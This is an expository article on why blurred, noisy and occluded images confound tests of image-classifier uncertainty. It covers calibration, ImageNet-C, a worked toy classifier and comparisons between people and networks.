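# Blurred, noisy and occluded images as tests of classifier uncertainty: what they confound and what can replace them

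## What is being measured when an image classifier is called uncertain?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into fixed classes such as dog breeds or kinds of road sign. Classifiers make mistakes, and one that signalled beforehand when it was likely to be wrong would be safer to rely on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network cannot confidently determine whether something is in the way. Researchers therefore look for signs of uncertainty in a network's output and internal computations. For this they need pictures that ought to make a network uncertain, which they usually make by degrading good ones. Synthetic degradation such as blur, pixel noise or heavy compression is called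 corruption, and its strength is called severity. Occlusion means covering part of the picture. A signal that rises as the damage gets worse may indicate uncertainty, but whether it does depends first on what uncertainty means for a network.

### From pixels to a class

Take a photograph of a cat and a network with three classes: cat, dog and fox. The network passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. Near the end it arrives at a feature vector, a list of numbers (often hundreds or thousands of them) that condenses whatever training has made useful for telling the classes apart. The output layer then computes one score per class, as a weighted sum of the features with a separate set of weights for each class. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the network converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of its $K$ classes into probabilities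 with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability and is the network's answer. Guo and colleagues use the word confidence for the probability of the chosen class.

Confidence looks only at the winner. Softmax entropy takes in the whole set of probabilities:

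$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. The maximum is about 1.10 for three classes and 6.91 for a thousand. The table shows the calculation for the cat photograph, first with the original logits and then with every logit halved.

| | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | Probability |
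|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.0 | 0.844 | 1.5 | 0.629 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.114 | 0.5 | 0.231 |
| Fox | 0.0 | 0.042 | 0.0 | 0.140 |
| Softmax entropy | | 0.524 | | 0.906 |

The classifier answers "cat" both times, but the entropy goes up by almost three quarters. The entropy doesn't show why the logits shrank. Blur might have wiped out the whiskers and the shape of the ears, but anything else that scaled the logits down by the same factor would give exactly the same entropy.

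Entropy is one of several measures of spread. For a quantity on a scale, such as the tilt of a line, researchers often use the standard deviation, which reflects how far apart the candidate answers are. Entropy ignores distance, which is not a problem when the classes have no order. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), the choice of measure follows from how wrong answers are penalized, because uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available answer. Squared error leads to the variance, and a logarithmic penalty leads to the entropy.

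### Whose uncertainty it is

The measures so far are calculated from a network's output, which is different from uncertainty in the ordinary sense. The clearest account of the difference comes from neuroscience. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, point out that most of what a brain represents, such as the orientation of an edge, is a state of the world, while uncertainty is a property of an observer's belief about the world. Whether a badly focused photograph shows a cat is a fact about the world, but the person who took it may know the answer while a stranger looking at the print does not. *It's all in your head* (2026) makes the same point about probability in general, arguing that uncertainty has to be personal because somebody else may know more than I do.

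An image is uncertain only relative to an observer. Walker and colleagues trace an observer's uncertainty to several sources. The image may be ambiguous, like a line drawing of a cube that can be seen in two ways, or noise may have obscured what it showed. The observer's own processing may also be noisy. The observer's assumptions about how such images are produced matter too, because the same smudge supports different conclusions under different assumptions. An observer can usefully be compared with an ideal observer, which knows how the images were produced and computes the exact class probabilities. Experimenters can often work out these probabilities for artificial stimuli in a laboratory task, but nobody can for ordinary photographs, which causes much of the difficulty in testing classifiers.

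It helps to distinguish a classifier's estimate, its stated confidence and a possible internal signal. The estimate is the network's answer, here "cat". The stated confidence is the probability that the softmax assigns to that answer or, more broadly, the whole set of output probabilities. This confidence can be high even when the estimate is wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test photographs that a strong network misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with a probability of 83 per cent and the other as a stone wall with 88 per cent. Softmax outputs are positive and add up to one, as probabilities must, but that does not guarantee that they describe how much doubt the picture leaves about the answer.

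The usual check on stated confidence is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single one. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes that a model that returned the overall class frequencies for every input would be perfectly calibrated but quite uninformative, since its output would not depend on the picture.

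An internal signal of uncertainty would be a quantity inside the network that varies with how open the answer is, whether or not the output reflects it. One candidate is the Mahalanobis distance, which is used to measure how far an image's features lie from the clusters formed by the training images. Another kind of network, the variational autoencoder, has a more explicit candidate. It compresses each image into a limited set of hidden variables and then tries to rebuild the image from them. For each hidden variable it produces a value and a width, and the width is supposed to express how uncertain the value is. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, as with any other internal quantity.

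### Two kinds of uncertainty, and what a confound is

Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for an observer who knows how the data arise, because the input does not determine the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more suitable training data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a tossed coin will come up heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person might be equally unsure about both, but only the second has an answer they could look up.

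"More suitable" is needed here, where many papers write only "more", because extra data of the same kind can leave ignorance unchanged. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example. Suppose inputs come in two types, and all the training data are of type 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At type 1, the label equals a hidden bit that the type 0 labels give no information about. After a million type 0 examples, a model is still completely uncertain about type 1, but this uncertainty is ignorance, since a single type 1 example removes it.

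In experimental design, a confound is a variable that changes together with the one under study, so that its effects can be mistaken for effects of the variable under study. Walker and colleagues use image contrast as an example. Lower contrast makes people less sure how a striped pattern is oriented, so activity in a brain area that responds only to contrast will also correlate with uncertainty.

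### ImageNet-C, and how it changed its job

The best-known collection of corrupted pictures is ImageNet-C. It builds on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes that has long served as the standard test for classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images, which networks do not see in training, and ran them through fifteen corruption algorithms:

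- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each algorithm runs at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions. Four further types, including Gaussian blur, let researchers tune a method without using the main set. Occlusion as such is missing, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes, although snow and frost hide parts of the scene. Experiments that cover part of an image therefore need other test images.

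Every corrupted picture keeps the label of its original, even at the top of a severity range that Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as running "from negligible to pulverizing". A severity level is a setting of the corruption algorithm and does not measure how much of the evidence for the class has gone, so level 3 of one corruption need not be as harmful as level 3 of another. Fog, for example, often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each network's errors on a corruption by those that AlexNet, an older network, makes on the same corruption.

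Hendrycks and Dietterich built the set of corrupted images to test robustness, meaning whether a network still gives the right label when the picture is poor. The rules discourage training on the corruptions, so that the test shows how a network handles ones it hasn't seen. ResNet-50, a common network that misclassifies 23.9 per cent of clean images, made on average 76.7 per cent as many errors as AlexNet on the corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better mostly because they were more accurate to start with. None of these measurements uses the network's confidence. For a companion set, which tests whether answers flip under tiny changes to the image, they deliberately left out the predicted probabilities because networks differ in calibration.

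In the same year, Ovadia and colleagues put the corrupted images to a second use, testing uncertainty. They applied sixteen types of corruption at five levels of severity to images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and examined the networks' output probabilities. They said they hoped predictions would become more uncertain as the images moved further from the training data, assuming accuracy fell. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a summary for a wider audience, Snoek and Nado (2020) went further and said that uncertainty would ideally rise in proportion to the loss of accuracy. In the tests, it mostly did not. This is a sensible standard for stated confidence, and because the test compares confidence with correct labels, it does not require treating severity as a measure of uncertainty.

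Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) go further in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They mix clean ImageNet images with ImageNet-C images of severity 2, a level that cuts accuracy by 27 per cent, and score each method by how reliably its uncertainty estimate is higher for the corrupted images. They present this as a test of epistemic uncertainty, but the estimate only has to predict whether an image has been corrupted. Researchers have also applied this kind of test to models that express their uncertainty in words, in *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), and to the detection of camouflaged animals and objects, in *COD10K-C* (2026). It is still commonly used. For example, *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) adds Gaussian noise of severities 1, 3 and 5 to CIFAR-10 images to see whether uncertainty estimates "remain meaningful".

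### The inference from severity to uncertainty

Much of this work relies on the following argument. Corrupting images lowers a classifier's accuracy, and more severe corruption lowers it further. An observer who is wrong more often has reason to be less certain, so uncertainty also rises with severity. Therefore any quantity that rises with severity, whether at the network's output or deep inside it, tracks uncertainty.

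Papers seldom state all of these steps, but quite a few rely on them. *Validating uncertainty in medical image translation* (2020) added Gaussian noise of five strengths to the test scans. The network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose with the noise "as expected", and the paper took this to show that the estimate captures aleatoric uncertainty. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) varied the background noise in computer-generated images. The aleatoric estimate generally rose with the noise while the epistemic estimate stayed flat. The paper concluded that each estimate captures the kind of uncertainty it is named for, but did not explain an abnormally high aleatoric value at a noise level of 1. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) lowered the resolution of images to simulate noisier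 data and also expected aleatoric uncertainty to rise.

The argument can also be used to fault an uncertainty signal. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, gradually blurred chest X-rays or added increasing pixel noise, and recorded the average width of the hidden variables. The width hardly changed in a standard variational autoencoder, even when the original was no longer recognisable. They consider this a defect, and the rising width in their own modified network the remedy. Their evidence also includes tests on images that lie between two digits and images from other datasets.

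*BEiTScore++* (2026) describes a model that rates how well a caption fits an image and gives an interval around its rating. The interval widened under moderate blur but narrowed again under the strongest blur. The paper attributes the narrowing to the model becoming confident again about the image and its caption. That may well be right, since a person can be quite sure that "two children on a beach" is a poor caption for a grey smear without having any idea what the smear shows. But if so, uncertainty about the caption's fit fell as the blur became more severe, so blur severity cannot be used to validate the interval as a measure of uncertainty.

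The method is still appealing because a few lines of code can produce any number of corrupted images without new photographs or labels. The main alternative, collecting several people's labels for each picture and measuring how much they disagree, costs far more. Severity comes in steps, so an experimenter can plot the results as a curve, and anyone can download ImageNet-C or regenerate it to compare results. The second step of the argument also has a sound basis. A corruption that works on the pixels alone, with no access to the label, cannot add information about the label, so an ideal observer's uncertainty, averaged over many images, cannot decrease.

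The last step has no such backing. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example of the problem in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*. A pedestrian who wants to cross a road at night does not trust her guess of when an approaching car will arrive. She may be tracking how uncertain the guess is, or she may only have learned to discount such guesses when it is dark, in which case she is tracking darkness. In that situation, she behaves the same either way. Likewise, a unit in a classifier that responded only to missing fine detail would track the severity of blur as closely as a genuine signal of uncertainty would.

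## What else changes when an image is blurred, made noisy or partly covered?

For the pedestrian at night, darkness and uncertainty came together. In a corrupted image, at least four things can change together, and any of them can alter a network's output or its internal activity:

- loss of information: even an ideal observer can infer less about the class
- change of class evidence: the content favours the right class less strongly, or favours another class
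- change of low-level statistics: contrast, edges, and the balance between coarse and fine detail
- departure from the training distribution: training fitted the network's weights to undamaged images, and they may not suit the new input

An ideal observer becomes less certain on average only when information is lost. Because information is a property of a whole set of images, a corruption that reduces it overall can still strengthen the evidence for a class in a single image, even when that class is wrong.

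Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) give examples in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* from a project in which several networks vote on the class of each corrupted image. Impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, gradually fills the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8. Low contrast hides a dog's fur, snout and ears, leaving a silhouette that could be a black cat's. A viewer would be sure that the damaged digit was an 8 unless they knew about the noise, in which case they would still consider a 5.

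Two corruptions of the same severity can produce very different error rates. At severity 3 on CIFAR-10, 17.4 per cent of the votes were wrong under elastic distortion and 64.6 per cent under frosted-glass blur. Because the voters are networks, these rates reflect both the evidence lost from the image and the networks' unfamiliarity with such input.

### Blur and pixel noise

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Its effect is easiest to see if one thinks of a picture as a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some very fine. Gaussian blur with a width of $\sigma$ pixels leaves a pattern that repeats every $L$ pixels with this fraction of its contrast:

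$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2}{L^2}\right)$$

After a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 2$ pixels, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 82 per cent of its contrast, and one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 0.7 per cent. Broad shapes survive, while edges soften and fine texture almost disappears. Some contrast always remains, so in principle someone who knew the blur could undo it. In practice, a 4-pixel pattern that spanned 100 grey levels before the blur spans less than one afterwards, and rounding to whole grey levels can erase it.

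Pixel noise adds a separate random value to each pixel. Broad shapes remain visible under noise too, because the random values largely cancel over an area. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the average of 100 pixels is off by only about 5. Fine detail covers too few pixels for the noise to cancel in this way.

Blur and noise deprive an ideal observer of much the same kind of information, but they have opposite effects on an image's low-level statistics because blur removes fine variation and noise adds it. A unit that tracked blur only by responding to missing fine detail would become less active as noise increased. Testing both corruptions would reveal this, but it would not rule out a unit that responded to any unusual amount of detail, high or low. Test images can also contain corruptions other than the one named. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images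 as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage.

Unfamiliar image statistics can cause errors even when the content seems intact. Zhao and Li (2020), in *Blurring Fools the Network*, blurred 250 ImageNet pictures from five classes. An algorithm adjusted the blur until the network's answer changed, though the starting setting was nearly always enough. ResNet-50 misclassified 95.2 per cent of the pictures with a nine-by-nine-pixel blur window and 47.6 per cent with a three-by-three window. The strongest responses in the network's feature maps had moved to other parts of the image. Zhao and Li judged that the blur had not changed what the pictures showed, but they did not test this with other people. If they are right, lost information explains few of these errors.

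### Covering part of the image

Occlusion removes information from an image more directly, by hiding one part and leaving the rest unchanged. Measuring how much accuracy must be lost as a result requires an observer close to the ideal. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) used people for this in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*. They cut objects of 23 classes out of video frames in which other things actually blocked the view. Twenty people labelled a sample of these pictures, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst from the analysis.

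| Share of object hidden | People | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Up to half | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| More than half | 80.0% | 77.2% |

The accuracy of the best network, a version of the Swin transformer, declined only slightly faster than people's did. Kassaw and colleagues point out that even an optimal model might lose accuracy when part of the object is hidden. The similar declines suggest that lost information accounts for much of the network's drop in accuracy here, although the pictures differed between levels.

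Artificial patches add content to an image as well as hiding part of it. Kassaw and colleagues placed several kinds of patch over unobstructed objects. With more than half of the object hidden, the transformer DeiT classified 78.5 per cent of the images correctly when the patches contained random noise, 74.8 per cent when they were black, and 35.9 per cent when they had a zebra print. The patches hid a similar share of the object each time, so most of the difference must come from what was on them. Zebra is one of the 23 classes, and the print may well have acted as evidence for it, though Kassaw and colleagues did not test this. The plain Swin network scored 76.2 per cent with the same zebra patches, so the effect also depends on the network.

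The shape of the covering also matters. Kassaw and colleagues hid objects behind thin lines, grids and tiny squares as well. For the same hidden area, Swin fell further behind people when the covering was in small pieces than when it was one solid box. Swin first cuts an image into squares of four by four pixels, and Kassaw and colleagues suspect that small pieces affect nearly all of these squares, while a large box leaves some untouched. Only five people took part in each of these comparisons.

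In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures and showed them to a ResNet-50 that had not been trained on such images. The network began to predict "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a flatworm behind randomly placed black squares as a crossword puzzle, a label that fits the pattern of squares. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant parts of the picture were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was black, most had little to do with the original object.

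Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate squares, so an experimenter can leave squares out instead of painting over them. Even with large parts of the image missing, the transformer mostly kept its answer or switched to a related class. Both networks lost the same regions, but only ResNet-50 received black squares in their place. The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the black squares. However, ResNet-50 became much steadier when Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with black squares, which also points to unfamiliar input as a cause of its earlier instability.

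Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, leaving the tumour in full view. Without changing the network, they trained a linear correction of its logits to make the answers for partly blacked-out scans match those for intact ones. This reduced the bias that blacking out had introduced, often by as much as retraining the whole network did. Because the correction uses only the logits, it cannot restore evidence that the network has lost, so a good part of the evidence must have reached the output.

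Covering part of an image may also fail to remove the information in that part. A black patch cut to the outline of a cat, for instance, would still show the cat's shape. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value can have this problem, and that random removal may add misleading information.

The next table sets out what each manipulation typically does.

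| | Information | Class evidence | Low-level statistics | Fit to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Fine detail lost, mostly through rounding and noise | Weaker where classes differ in detail | Softer edges, less fine variation | Poor if training images were sharp |
| Pixel noise | Fine detail lost, broad shapes largely kept | Weaker, or shifted by chance patterns | More fine variation | Poor even where people see the object easily |
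| Occlusion | Covered content lost, the rest kept | Weaker, plus whatever the patch resembles | New edges and flat or textured areas | Depends on the patch and on the network |

### A classifier small enough to work out by hand

Since these changes happen together in photographs, it helps to look at a case where each can be calculated. Suppose that there are two equally common classes and that the network has reduced each image to a single feature $x$. In one class, $x$ follows a Normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $+1$ and variance 1. In the other, the mean is $-1$ and the variance is the same. The correct logit in favour of the positive class is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

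$$-\frac{(x-1)^2}{2} + \frac{(x+1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

A well-trained classifier therefore computes $2x$ and predicts "positive" when the result is above zero. It is right 84.1 per cent of the time, when $x$ falls on the correct side of zero. Its mean confidence is also 84.1 per cent, because its probabilities are the true ones. Now suppose the images deteriorate but the classifier stays the same.

(a) Adding random noise of variance 3 to the feature leaves the means at $+1$ and $-1$ but raises the variance to 4, and accuracy falls to 69.1 per cent. No classifier could do better with the noisy feature. The correct logit is now $0.5x$, because a noisier feature should get less weight, but the classifier still computes $2x$ and so is overconfident. For a reading of $x = 1$, it gives a confidence of 88.1 per cent when 62.2 per cent would be right. Noise also produces more extreme readings, so mean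 confidence rises to 88.5 per cent.

(b) Attenuation halves the feature, as a simple stand-in for the way blur weakens contrast. Every reading stays on the same side of zero, so accuracy remains 84.1 per cent. No information is lost, because doubling the feature would restore it. But the classifier is not adjusted for the halving, so its logits are half as large as they should be. Mean confidence drops to 73.5 per cent, which makes the classifier underconfident.

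In case (c), occlusion, the classifier adds up the logits of four independent features of this kind, and its accuracy is 97.7 per cent. Replacing two of the features with zero lowers accuracy to 92.1 per cent, the best that two features allow. A feature of zero contributes a logit of zero, as a missing feature should, so mean confidence also drops to 92.1 per cent and the classifier remains calibrated.

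The table adds two variants that come closer to real images.

| Degradation | Best possible accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, intact | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Noise of variance 3 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 88.5% |
| Feature halved | 84.1% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Feature halved, then noise of variance 0.25 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Four features, intact | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
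| Two of four set to 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Two of four set to +1 | 92.1% | 74.9% | 91.0% |

Noise removes information but raises the classifier's confidence, while attenuation lowers confidence without removing information. A neutral patch removes information and lowers confidence by the right amount. A researcher who used the severity of the damage as a measure of uncertainty would wrongly conclude that the same classifier is insensitive to uncertainty under noise and sensitive to it under attenuation. No single rescaling of the output would correct both cases, because the logits need to be divided by four under noise and doubled under attenuation.

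Real blur also destroys information, because rounding and sensor noise obscure the weakened detail. In the model, halving the feature and then adding noise of variance 0.25 cuts accuracy to 76.0 per cent. The classifier happens to stay perfectly calibrated, because the noise makes it overconfident by exactly as much as the halving makes it underconfident. With slightly more or less noise, it would be miscalibrated.

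A real patch is rarely neutral. If the patch sets the two covered features to $+1$, it adds 4 to every logit. The classifier then gets nearly all positive images right but only half of the negative ones. Accuracy is 74.9 per cent and mean confidence is 91.0 per cent, even though the two uncovered features hold enough information for 92.1 per cent accuracy. Subtracting 4 from every logit would fully correct this, as the linear correction did for the brain scans.

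A real network computes its features from pixels through many nonlinear steps, so pixel noise may not reach the output layer as noise around an unchanged mean. It may instead shrink the features or push them all in one direction, and confidence may then fall. The model shows only what can happen, so we have to measure a given network to learn which case applies.

An experiment on handwritten digits comes close to case (b). In *Classification and Uncertainty Quantification of Corrupted Data Using Supervised Autoencoders*, Joppich, Dorn and colleagues (2021) trained a network on clean digits, with an encoder that classified each digit and a decoder that rebuilt it. For a damaged image, they then searched for the clean digit that best explained it, given the known blur, mask and noise level. Strong blur severely reduced the encoder's accuracy but did little harm to the search, so most of the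 information about the class had survived the blur but the encoder could not use it. Noise harmed the search more, reducing its accuracy from 86.2 to 58.0 per cent as the noise variance rose from 0.1 to 1, although some of that loss may be due to approximations in the method.

Joppich and colleagues also calculated how much the plausible reconstructions of each image differed. This spread rose with the severity of the corruption but was about the same for right and wrong answers. It would therefore pass a test that checked only whether a signal rises with severity, but it is of little use for spotting mistakes.

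Test sets like these are commonly classed as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each class given the input does not. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) class ImageNet-C this way in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. In the model, that description holds for the neutral patch and, by coincidence, for halving with added noise. It fails for noise alone, which lowers the class probability at $x = 1$ from 88.1 to 62.2 per cent. Treating corruption as pure covariate shift therefore assumes away the change in uncertainty that the experiment is meant to study.

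### Why the labels of ImageNet-C cannot supply the correct uncertainty

An experimenter could resolve this by comparing a network's signal with the correct uncertainty for each picture, but ImageNet-C offers only the labels of the undamaged originals. Treated as a probability distribution, a label puts 100 per cent on one class, so its entropy is zero at every severity from 1 to 5. In the one-feature model, too, a positive image stays positive however much noise one adds. The label records what was in front of the camera, which the damaged picture may no longer show. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses corrupted images for a different purpose, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object and makes classification impractical.

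With the labels, a researcher can measure accuracy and check calibration over many pictures. But the network's error rate at each severity is not the correct uncertainty for that severity, because it includes mistakes that an ideal observer would not make. With the biased patch in the model, the network is wrong for 25.1 per cent of the images, and an ideal observer for 7.9 per cent. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared networks with people on 14 corruptions that ran continuously from the original image to complete distortion. People were more robust, and by a wider margin than earlier benchmarks had shown. An error rate is also an average, and the pictures at severity 3, for example, may range from perfectly clear to unrecognisable.

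People's answers can supply part of what is missing. In *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) took 200 animal pictures, cropped them or applied one of fifteen corruptions at strengths from 1 to 10, and collected answers from 134 people for each. People could choose one of ten mammals or an option for pictures that were uncertain, unrecognisable or showed none of the ten. Their answers give a distribution for each picture, which distinguishes doubt between two animals from failure to see any animal. Lee and colleagues then measured the distance between various networks' outputs and the human answers, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The smallest distance was 0.079 on ordinary photographs and 0.543 on the cropped and corrupted ones.

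Human doubt need not match that of an ideal observer either. The pictures in CIFAR-10 measure 32 by 32 pixels, but their labels come from internet searches for larger images, and people removed wrong labels after the images were shrunk. For a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people classified each small test picture from scratch, and their answers were less certain. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, used these answers to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a two-class version of the test. Their estimate was higher than the 0.05 per cent error rate that an existing network had already reached. The small pictures evidently contained more information about the original labels than people could extract.

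For whole datasets, there is a partial way around the missing ground truth. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, test estimates of the best achievable performance by adding random errors to the labels. They calculate how much a known error rate should change the optimum, then check whether an estimate changes accordingly. This doesn't require knowing the optimum itself, but it only tests estimates for a whole dataset, so the correct uncertainty for any single blurred photograph remains unknown.

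## How much of the effect is lost information and how much is unfamiliar input?

Some of the extra mistakes a network makes on degraded images are unavoidable because the images no longer hold enough information about the class. The rest come from the network's failure to use the information that is left. Experiments often consider only the unavoidable kind. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025), a study of how to choose an answer from a classifier's probabilities, tests unchanged models on increasingly blurred images. The stated reason is that blur makes the features less informative and so evens out the class probabilities, and that even a human expert would struggle with the blurriest picture. But the models had not been adapted to blur, so their probabilities may also change because the input is unfamiliar.

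Two comparisons help to separate the causes. If people still recognise the object in a degraded image, the information must be there. If a network recovers after training on the degradation, its earlier failure was largely due to unfamiliarity. Both comparisons rest on the same arithmetic. Let $A_0$ be the network's accuracy on intact images, $A$ its accuracy on degraded ones, and $A^*$ the best accuracy that any observer could reach on the degraded ones. Then

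$$A_0 - A = (A_0 - A^*) + (A^* - A)$$

Here $A_0 - A^*$ is the loss nobody could avoid, and $A^* - A$ is the loss from the network's failure to use the information that remains. For photographs $A^*$ is unknown, but it is at least as high as any actual observer's score. Suppose a network's accuracy drops from 95 to 40 per cent when images are degraded, while people get 85 per cent of the same degraded images right. Then at least 45 points of the drop are avoidable, and at most 10 come from lost information.

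A score also sets a minimum for the information itself. *End-to-End Optimization of Incoherent Imaging for Classification Under Detector-Limited Readout* (2026), which concerns the design of optics for classifiers, measures it as mutual information, the average number of bits that the recorded image supplies about the class. Fano's inequality links this quantity to the lowest achievable error rate. Rearranged for $K$ equally common classes and an observer with error rate $e$, it gives

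$$I \ge \log_2 K - h(e) - e\log_2(K-1)$$

where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. With 16 classes, an image can supply at most 4 bits. An observer who is right 70 per cent of the time proves that the images supply at least 1.9 of them.

### Twelve degradations, people and networks

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) made both comparisons in one project, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They degraded ImageNet pictures in twelve ways. Two changed the colours, to greyscale or to opposite hues, and a third lowered the contrast. Four others blurred the picture, kept only its fine detail, rotated it, or added uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. Two altered the striped patterns that make up an image, either moving each one at random or giving each one the same strength in every picture. The last three warped the picture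 with a program called Eidolon, at different settings.

Three to six people took part in each experiment, for a total of 82,880 trials. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by visual noise, to limit feedback processing in the brain, since the networks pass each image through their layers only once. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The three networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrower classes, so the researchers added up the probabilities of the classes in each category.

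People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People had a small advantage at low contrast and on both manipulations of the striped patterns, and a larger one under blur, uniform noise, rotation and the other distortions. People still classified about 75 per cent of pictures correctly at 30 per cent contrast with noise that moved each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range. As the images got worse, the networks also gave most of their answers from a few classes, which lowered the entropy of their response distribution.

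Much of the information had therefore survived, and people could use it even though they had never practised on many of these distortions. But this doesn't show why the networks failed. Geirhos and colleagues considered three explanations: the architecture might be too weak, the training images too clean, or the training method inadequate.

To find out, they trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on the 16 categories. Some networks saw a single manipulation, some saw uniform noise plus one other, and two saw everything except one type of noise. The training included salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Networks that had trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin, so the architecture and the training method were good enough. But what they learned hardly carried over from one type of noise to the other:

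| Training images | Accuracy on uniform or salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|
| The same noise as in the test | above 70% |
| Only the other of the two noises | close to chance (6.25%) |
| Eight manipulations, without the noise in the test | 11 to 14% |

A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise could barely classify images with uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. By the arithmetic above, at least 56 points of the shortfall in the bottom row are avoidable, and lost information accounts for at most 30 points even when the shortfall is measured from a perfect score. A change in the entropy of such a network's output under uniform noise would therefore be poor evidence that the network had detected a loss of information, because most of the shortfall has another cause.

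One of the smaller findings is less secure. Networks trained on uniform noise and another distortion did better than those trained on a single distortion, but they also trained for twice as long. Geirhos and colleagues found that longer training on uniform noise alone helped too.

### Newer networks and the limits of human observers

Blur and noise are no longer unfamiliar to many networks. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of web pictures used to train many recent networks, and easily found images resembling each group of corruptions in ImageNet-C. The same blurred test picture can therefore be unfamiliar to a network trained only on ImageNet but ordinary to one trained on web pictures. Accuracy drops under blur for different reasons in the two networks, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

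Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should hardly ever occur online and tested 58 networks and 19 people on 16 categories. The best human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2 per cent, and typical human scores averaged 47.0 per cent. The network EVA scored 67.5 per cent, and the 2024 general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1 and 50.2 per cent. In 2018, people were well ahead of networks on most distortions.

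They then trained one network further on the distorted images to find out how much usable information was left. One distortion redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes, each in the average colour of the area it covers. At the strongest setting, the network's accuracy rose from 19.4 to 90.0 per cent. Another distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small, unrelated photographs with matching colours. Accuracy on these mosaics rose only from 14.7 to 47.7 per cent, either because the information was gone or because the network hadn't learned to extract it.

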